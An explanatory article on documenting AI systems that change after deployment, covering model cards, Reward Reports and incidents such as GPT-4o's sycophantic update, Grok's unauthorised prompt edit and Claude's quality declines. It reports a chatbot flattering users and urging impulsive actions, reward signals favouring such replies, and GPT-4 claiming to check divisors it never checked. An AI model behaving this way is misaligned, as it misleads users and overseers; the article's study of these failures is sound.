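# Documenting AI systems that keep learning or being updated after deployment

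## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what do its documents record?

AI documentation consists of written records that help people outside a development team learn what an AI system is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it falls short. Most of these records describe the system on a single date, usually its release, but many systems keep changing afterward. Once a system is deployed, meaning that people outside the team have started using it, the developer may retrain it, rewrite its instructions, or replace it with a successor under the same name. Its users and what they ask of it also change.

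### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point during training. To deploy a model, a company copies a checkpoint onto its servers. Conversations do not by themselves change the weights. When a chatbot uses a name that a user gave it last week, it is usually because the software around the model stored a note and pasted it into the new conversation.

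OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes how the company trains its models. It starts with a base model that can already predict text. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) using a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

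The scores come from reward signals. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The signals and their relative weights make up the optimization target, which training pushes the system to maximise. The weights matter as much as the signals. In an invented case with two signals, accuracy and user approval, each running from 0 to 1, a reply that corrects the user's mistake scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a reply that goes along with the mistake scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent, the correction scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy counts for 40 per cent, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.60, and training will produce more replies like it.

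The vocabulary of rewards also fits systems that are not trained with reinforcement learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any system that acts, receives feedback and adjusts. At each step the system takes an action in its current situation and receives a reward r. The goal of training is to find the way of acting that gives the largest total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A team that retrains a video app every night on its viewers' clicks is also pursuing a reward, even if the team doesn't call it that.

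### What can change after release

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements that a person sees, can change within minutes, too quickly for anyone to document each version. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described its own system in *Monolith* (2022). One group of machines trains on users' actions as they stream in, and every few minutes or less it sends the numbers in the model (its weights) that have changed since the last transfer to the machines that serve recommendations. Updating a model from data that arrives while it is in use is called online learning. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for live-stream advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. It trains continually on incoming feedback and periodically passes new weights to the live system, because the products on offer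 in a live stream can change within minutes.

Language models tend to change in larger steps, though the time between steps is shrinking. The older practice is to produce a new fine-tune every couple of months. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, all under the name GPT-4o.

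New weights may be trained toward the same optimization target as the old ones or a different one, and the two cases look alike from outside. In its update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the software around the model, which the developer can change without any training. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words. To curb the flattery quickly, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began to restore the earlier model on Monday. Stored memories of a user also affect replies, and OpenAI saw cases in which they made the flattery worse. Tools, such as web search, can change in the middle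 of a job. The 30 October 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the service other developers use to access its models, describes an update that lets them replace an agent's tools during a session. Safety filters are also separate from the model's weights. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra that can stop a conversation for review.

The serving software, which carries inputs to the model and outputs back, can also change. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Results from picture tests run on 23 September no longer applied to the deployed system two days later, although the models' names had not changed.

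A system can also go out of date without any of its parts changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of a model released that September, so the model's weights lacked the summer's news from the first day. The way people use a system can change too. By spring 2025 OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, which made different tests important. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) measured such drift in an industrial recommender by comparing each day's mix of users and items with that of a fixed starting day. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become less alike. The divergence kept rising throughout the measurement period. Gilbert and colleagues use the term exogenous feedback for drift that the system itself causes. Route-planning software,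 for instance, can send so many drivers down a short cut that the short cut jams.

Users can see little of this. They can see the product's name, the tools on offer and the tone of the replies, and a release note may announce a new version. For example, OpenAI listed a "GPT-5.5 Instant Update" for ChatGPT on 28 May 2026, which updated the model but kept its name. Users normally cannot see the reward signals, how these are weighted, or the serving software. They also cannot see the model's weights unless the developer offers them for download. If a chatbot becomes chattier, a user cannot tell from the conversation whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or an entry in its memory.

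### Names that move and names that stay put

Companies that build products on a model can avoid some of these changes by using a pinned version, a name that always refers to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind each ID stays the same for the lifetime of that ID. This guarantee does not cover the convenience aliases that Anthropic accepts for some older models, which are names that the developer can redirect to a different model. Google offers both kinds of name for its Gemini models: "stable" names, which usually keep the same model, and "latest" names, which Google redirects at every new release after two weeks' notice by email.

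OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes an alias that follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 28 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The alias's definition also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in May and June to the latest model available to paying subscribers from August. OpenAI sensibly recommends other models for production use. It offers snapshots so that customers can lock in one version of a model and get consistent behaviour, but the only snapshot it lists for chat-latest is the alias itself.

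Pinning keeps only the weights unchanged. It doesn't protect against bugs like the one in image encoding or against changes in the world.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

The first of the standard documents was for data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. The maintenance questions include how often the dataset will be updated and how users will be told. Gebru and colleagues wanted an updated datasheet with each updated dataset, but they did not intend datasheets to serve as version tracking. They said that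 data which changes very frequently would probably need different questions and a different workflow. For a stream, they suggested recording the number of examples per second, because the total means little.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to models. A model card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections: model details, intended use, the factors across which performance may vary, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The central part is test results for separate groups of people, because a good average can hide that a model works badly for some of them, as happened with commercial face recognition, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

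Mitchell and colleagues' first worked example is a model card for version 1 of a 2018 neural network that detects smiles in photographs. They trained the network on one part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on another. They calculated four error rates by age and gender at a single decision threshold. The false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" predictions that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups, and they suggested that further fine-tuning on pictures of older men might help.

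If a photo app followed that advice, or retrained the classifier every week on its customers' pictures, the error rates in the card would describe a model that nobody was using. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) uses the smile classifier to criticise model cards for assuming that a snapshot of performance at one time can support general conclusions about the system. This criticism would be a little harsh if applied to the whole paper by Mitchell and colleagues, because their second example compares version 1 of a classifier for toxic comments with version 5. Version 1 did badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", version 5 was more even, and they concluded that a card needs updating with each release. Model cards can therefore handle new versions, but they are much less useful when a system has no distinct releases or when the change lies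 outside the model.

As chatbots grew more capable, developers turned to longer documents. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 3, with an addendum for the later 3.5 models, and then system cards for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4. A system card is a developer's longer report on a released model, including safety tests of, for example, whether testers could provoke harmful behaviour or whether the model could help with a cyberattack. OpenAI said in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which excludes the smaller updates between them.

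Other documents also depend on the model staying fixed. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each refers to a specific set of weights. The paper therefore treats "loss of certification" as the main drawback of letting a deployed model keep learning, ahead of the computing time.

### Why not a new card after every update?

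Gilbert and colleagues gave three reasons why this remedy would fall short. They proposed the Reward Report, a living document on what a system optimises for and why.

The effects of updates accumulate. Each new version affects people and institutions that earlier versions have already influenced, and a series of updates can undo efforts to limit harm or to spread benefits more evenly. A card based on tests of the latest model alone will miss this. Mehta and colleagues see a related difficulty in systems with many interacting parts. To spot hostile users, Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3 used a classifier that relied on user feedback, crowdworker evaluations from before release and other safety classifiers. A separate card for every classifier would not have explained how the whole system behaved.

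A model card also has no place for designers to explain why they chose to optimise one thing over another, what they expected to happen as a result, or what evidence would change their minds, although it does have a place for the training algorithm and the reasons behind the test metrics. Ten successive cards might show a chatbot's accuracy falling without revealing that someone had decided to give user ratings more influence. Issuing cards more often would not fix this, which makes it the strongest of the three reasons.

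Finally, a fixed interface can hide changes to the model behind it. A program can send the same request to the same address for a year while the developer replaces the model that answers, and a reader of the card may not be able to tell whether it describes the current model. Pinned versions largely solve this problem for software developers who use them, but people using a chatbot usually can't pin a version.

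## What has gone wrong when a system changed and its documentation did not?

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, and ChatGPT's users had no pinned version to fall back on. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. The longer post-mortem of 2 May 2025 contains enough detail to follow the decision step by step.

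### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI builds each such update from many small adjustments to training, which staff test separately and then combine into a single model to evaluate for launch. This time the adjustments included changes to how the model used user feedback and memory, and to how fresh its data was. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes added a training signal from user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and weakened the primary signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

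The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy.

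The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's measures of success in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that fed the new reward signal. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will probably get them in a test too, whether or not its answers are better for users.

OpenAI released the update because the numbers were good, despite a few experts' vague unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. After the stopgap edit to the system prompt, OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

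OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it had expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little about them. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the launch process had no test for it, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

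### What a record of the reward signals could have shown

If OpenAI had kept a log of its optimization target, reviewers reading it in the week before launch would have seen a new signal drawn from user ratings and, if the log gave weights, whether the older signals now counted for less. A good entry would also have listed the signal's known weaknesses, including that ratings tend to reward agreement. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and someone who read the entry might well have asked for a sycophancy test. The testers would also have had a possible explanation for their unease.

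The log could not have shown that the model was sycophantic, because it would have described what went into training, and nobody was measuring sycophancy. A log of rewards alone would also have left out the changes to memory and data.

Even the weights can be misleading, because a signal's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. In an invented example, accuracy counts for 80 per cent of a reply's total score and user approval for 20. One reply scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and another scores 0.88 and 0.9. The second has the higher total, 0.884 against 0.80, even though it is slightly less accurate. If most replies to a question are about equally accurate, training will favour the ones users prefer.

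A later, less serious case at the same company had a similar cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The signal was meant to encourage a playful style, but it also gave higher scores to metaphors about creatures.

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, which did not look especially alarming. It rose further with GPT-5.4. Investigators then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. They compared how reward signals had scored training outputs with and without creature words such as "goblin" on the same tasks. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with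 creature words higher.

The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused a model's outputs as fine-tuning data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI had to use a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures in its coding tool, Codex.

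An entry reading "reward for a playful, nerdy style" would have been accurate, but nobody would have predicted the goblins from it. It would have helped later, when investigators needed a list of possible causes. They would still have had to compare the reward signal's scores with the model's outputs.

### Edited prompts and changed settings

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder (2025) reported that the change was made in the early hours of that day. It bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized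 modification'*. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated history of every edit to a file. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders see the changes that xAI chooses to upload. It would not necessarily have exposed this one, since a person who evades review is unlikely to update the public copy. For that, xAI would need software that reads the prompt actually in use, compares it with the last approved version and raises an alarm if they differ.

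Authorised changes can do damage as well. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which touched the models' weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
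- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software go on clearing it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

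Anthropic had documented the first change in a message inside the program that explained the new default. Later notices reminded users that they could raise the setting, but most stayed on medium. They ended up with a tool they liked less, even though they had been told about the change and how to undo it.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop on one test only later, when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

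One user, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline from outside Anthropic by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's account did not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims but that the symptoms matched closely. Laurenzo could do this analysis because the sessions left files behind, but most chatbot users have no comparable records. Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of tests on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it has built tools to make such changes easier to audit.

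### Faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave worse answers, though no one had deliberately changed its behaviour. Anthropic runs the same models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind of chip needs its own adjustments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

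The first was a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a faulty configuration on the servers with Google's chips, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

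The third fault was in the step that picks each next piece of text. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the serving software can limit the choice to the few most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these on Google's chips. A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method select the wrong ones. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

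Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start of one of these bugs to 5 August. Anthropic opened the incident about a month later, in early September. The log lists the service for software developers among those affected, so customers who had pinned a version also received the bad answers.

Anthropic's own tests had missed all this. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage in the test results. Privacy rules that most users would support also slowed the diagnosis, because they limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

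### Measuring changes from outside

When a developer publishes little about an update, outsiders can only ask the service the same questions at different times and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt. Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to four dated snapshots that OpenAI offered, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The tasks included 500 questions on whether a number was prime, 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and 50 easy programming problems. The researchers also repeated the sensitive questions with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training.

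| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers correctly identified | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programs accepted after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

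The first row drew attention because many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the test had measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In the transcripts, the March version of GPT-4 would list a number's possible factors and then state that none of them divided it, without doing any division.

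Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixture fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The March version may therefore have been doing better than guessing, although the two sets of composites may have differed in difficulty because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. The programming results support Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point, since GPT-4's code had improved by June but now came wrapped in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Zou similarly said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

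The distinction was little help to a business that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program, because its product had stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and added that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so developers could not put off the change for long. A one-line release note about the formatting marks would have saved developers some trouble.

Snapshots at least let researchers know which version they are testing, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used OpenAI's movable alias for the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT. Another AI model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories over 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In mid-August 2025, an earlier benchmark's run of the same 14 opening prompts had produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour,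 such as pushback. In early October the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for the GPT-4o alias barely changed, which makes a difference in the testing procedure a less likely explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can change the next day. That seems too strong to me, since the August results are still true of the August model. But a reader could not tell from the alias when those results had stopped applying.

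Outside testers also need a way to tell a real change from chance, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27 per cent of its answers changed between March and June, while asking the same version twice changed only 2.8 per cent in March and 7 per cent in June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this kind of repeat test a standard first step, called the null test, in which testers compare two samples from one unchanged model and treat any difference as noise. Kaplan also wants testers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed.

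Kaplan then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Commercial updates may not behave like this deliberately damaged model, but a tester who ignores the reasoning setting could miss a real change. Anthropic changed such a setting in Claude Code in March 2026.

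### Which records would have helped?

| Case | Most useful record | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Reward signals, with their weights and known weaknesses | A reason to test for sycophancy before launch |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Reward signals, with examples of what each one scores highly | A shorter search for the cause |
| Grok's political replies | Automatic history of the live system prompt | An alarm when the unapproved edit took effect |
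| Claude Code's decline | Dated list of prompt and product changes, with test results | Complaints matched to particular changes |
| Claude's serving faults | Dated list of server changes, with regular tests of the live service | Earlier detection |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | Release notes on behaviour and formatting | Time for developers to adapt their software |
| The GPT-5 alias | Dated history of the model behind the name | A warning that old test results had expired |

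A log of optimization targets would have been most useful in the two OpenAI training cases, though it might have prevented the problem only in the first. The Grok and Claude Code cases called for a record of the software around the model. In the 2023 case and the alias case, the people who most needed the information were outside the company, so an internal log would not have reached them.

Claude's compiler bug is the hardest case for any log. People can record the changes they decide to make, but nobody decided to make this one, and the bug had sat unnoticed in the compiler. A list of server changes might have helped engineers work out when the bug began to cause problems, but to discover it they needed tests of the live service sensitive enough to detect an occasional badly chosen word.

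## What are Reward Reports, and how does their change log work?

A Reward Report records what a system optimises for, why its designers chose that, what they expected and what happened. Gilbert and colleagues proposed the format in 2022 and revised their paper in 2023. They want designers to start the document before release and keep revising it afterwards. Four of the five authors had already outlined the idea in a whitepaper for policymakers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the format with datasheets and model cards, which describe a dataset or a model that already exists.

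### Three kinds of feedback

Reward Reports grew out of a distinction between three kinds of feedback. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction with the example of a thermostat.

Control feedback is a reaction to the present situation under a fixed rule. For example, a thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold. A chatbot responds to the whole conversation so far, so if the user writes "shorter, please", the next answer is shorter, even though the model's weights stay the same.

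Behaviour feedback changes the rule. A smart thermostat might learn from past temperatures to heat the house more aggressively in winter. A chatbot's developer might collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train the next version on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Because those ratings come from conversations with earlier versions, each version influences the ones after it. Gilbert and colleagues also count it as behaviour feedback when a developer improves a prompt in response to how the system has performed.

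Exogenous feedback passes through the world outside the system. People in a warmer house wear lighter clothes, and other appliances may use more electricity. For chatbots, Gilbert and colleagues point to effects on web search and various kinds of writing. If students hand in chatbot-written essays, for instance, teachers may set different assignments, and students will then ask the chatbot for different things. This can happen even if the developer never changes the weights.

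Designers could in principle include such effects in the reward, but the system would then have to observe much more of the world and plan much further ahead. Gilbert and colleagues therefore regard some exogenous feedback as unavoidable. They propose tracking it in writing instead, so the document has to change over time.

### Why the language of reinforcement learning?

Gilbert and colleagues use the vocabulary of rewards so widely because it draws attention to a system's objective, which matters even when the predictions are identical. Two navigation apps with the same traffic model can send drivers down different roads if one minimises travel time and the other minimises fuel use.

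Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, is a special case of this framework. The reward is accuracy, and the horizon, meaning how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions, is a single step. Describing an ordinary classifier this way requires its designers to state that they are ignoring everything after the first step, though the description can seem laboured. The whitepaper also calls companies' repeated use of ordinary machine learning "human-driven RL", because engineers do by hand some of what a learning algorithm would do automatically.

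The whitepaper also uses this vocabulary to sort design choices by the risks they bring. Besides the horizon, designers choose the reward, the information the system receives, and whether it will operate among other learning systems. A badly specified reward for getting through a maze quickly might teach a program to avoid the maze. A self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface doesn't account for pedestrians, so they have to avoid the car.

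Reinforcement learning theory often assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what comes next, whatever happened before. Gilbert and colleagues concede that language models do not meet this condition exactly, and note that a long exchange can influence a user well after it ends.

### The six sections of the template

| Section | What the designers write down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates during which this reward applies, whom to contact, and where to read more |
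| Optimization intent | The goal, why a learning system suits it better than fixed rules, the performance and oversight metrics, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose job the system takes over, who else has a stake in it, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them |
| Implementation | How they built the reward and weighted its parts, what they left out of the system's view, where the data come from, how often they retrain, and any small technical tricks with large effects |
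| Evaluation | How they tested the system, what they found, how far the results apply to the live system, and what standards it must meet |
| System maintenance | When they will next revise the report, what would make them do so sooner, and a change log |

Most of the questions require designers to give reasons. Designers explain where the reward's measures came from and how they decided on the scaling. They also state how often the system is retrained and why they chose that frequency. The evaluation section can refer to an existing model card or datasheet, since Gilbert and colleagues meant Reward Reports to supplement those documents.

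### Metrics inside and outside the reward

The second section separates performance metrics, which the system is trained to improve, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. For each oversight metric, designers explain why they left it out and why it still needs monitoring.

The Reward Report for MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997, has a simple example. The site orders films by this score:

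0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(popularity)

Popularity is the number of ratings a film has received in the past ten days, and each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose one film has ranks of 0.80 for predicted rating and 1.0 for popularity, and another has 0.85 and 0.2. The first scores 0.82 and the second 0.785, so the more popular film comes first, although the user would probably like the other slightly more. The researchers watch the oversight metrics, which include monthly active users and the number of times each user logs in, but do not optimise for them.

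Keeping some measures out of the reward protects against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o lacked this protection because user ratings were part of both the training and the test. How often the model endorsed a user's mistake would have been a better oversight metric.

The template counts a number as a performance metric if designers use it to tune the system by hand, even if the training software never uses it. This is sensible, because a team that tries ten versions and keeps the one with the most returning users is optimising for returning users, whatever its reward formula contains.

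### Cadence, triggers and the change log

In the last section, designers set and justify a reporting cadence, the interval at which they plan to revisit the report. They then list update triggers, events that should make them revisit it early. Gilbert and colleagues suggest two: an oversight or performance metric crosses a safety threshold, or a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit does so.

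A Reward Report ends with a change log. Each entry gives the date of an update, what prompted it in light of earlier reports, and what the designers have learned from running the system. Gilbert and colleagues call the log the key difference between their format and other documentation for machine learning. According to the whitepaper, designers should also record the rewards and features they considered and rejected, so that they can return to them if the system misbehaves. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, part of an online course, Lambert describes a log in which designers enter changes to data or training and users enter harmful or unexpected behaviour they have noticed.

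The fullest example of a log is fictional. Project Flow is a real simulator for testing automated vehicles in traffic. Gilbert and colleagues imagined that its developers had trained a controller for a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley, and that California's transport department, Caltrans, was running it. The controller advises automated cars on lanes and acceleration in order to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at time t is:

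r(t) = v* − |v* − v(t)| − α Σᵢ max(h* − hᵢ(t), 0)

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic, v* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ(t) is the gap in seconds in front of automated car i. Any gap below h*, which is one second, brings a penalty. The constant α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two automated cars are each half a second too close to the vehicle in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 = 19.9. The slow traffic lowers the reward fifty times as much as the two short gaps do. A reader could not have guessed this from a statement that the system rewards "speed and safe distances".

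The imagined log has six entries:

- **v0.1, 8 October 2020.** The designers draft the report after testing in simulation only.
- **v0.2, 1 January 2021.** The controller goes live. Caltrans and the two cities agree to review it every six weeks.
- **v0.3, 14 February.** It performs worse than the simulation predicted. The designers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain.
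- **v0.4, 1 April.** Caltrans reports that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles. Officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone, since accidents and drivers' complaints have not risen.
- **v0.5, 15 May.** Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and make no other substantial changes.
- **v0.6, 12 June.** Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the log, conclude that the controller has been discouraging these vehicles from using the exit, and set up a taskforce.

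The log helped officials find the cause quickly. The oversight metric had shown the problem four weeks before the emergency meeting, but nobody had to act on it because the parties had never agreed how large a shift was "significant" enough for a new report. If they had set a threshold in April, they would have had to make a decision in May.

The authors wrote both the problem and its discovery into the example, so it cannot show that logs work in practice. It does show how easily logs become inconsistent, since the section on failure modes dates the first record of the diesel problem to v0.3, while the change log dates it to v0.4.

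### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a chatbot that would improve through conversations with the public. Gilbert and colleagues wrote its Reward Report from published material, with help from Meta's team, so the report is a fair test of how much outsiders can document.

Some informative entries describe what users could do. A user who gave a message a thumbs-down could mark it as spam, irrelevant, rude or wrong, or type in another reason. Users could also click on a message to see whether the bot had searched the internet or drawn on its memory. They could contest its behaviour only by voting messages down or writing to the project's GitHub page, where response times varied widely.

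The best part is the discussion of whether the test results were valid. Users of the largest version marked only 4 per cent of its messages as good and flagged 1.15 per cent as off topic. Meta planned to train on this feedback, but if people vote only on exceptionally good or bad messages, the ratings could make the bot look much better than it is. Paid testers were an imperfect substitute because their conversations were only 15 messages long and they were less likely than ordinary users to call the smaller version's replies rude.

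The entries on the optimization target are less clear. One lists user votes and the outputs of safety classifiers as performance metrics, while another describes the reward as based on minimising safety risk. The oversight metrics are the share of unsafe messages and users' ratings and responses. The template is supposed to separate the optimization target from the oversight metrics, but the same kinds of measure appear in both. The stated goal is to keep up a conversation, to learn from feedback, or some mixture of the two within safety limits, and the report adds that Meta might change its priorities after release.

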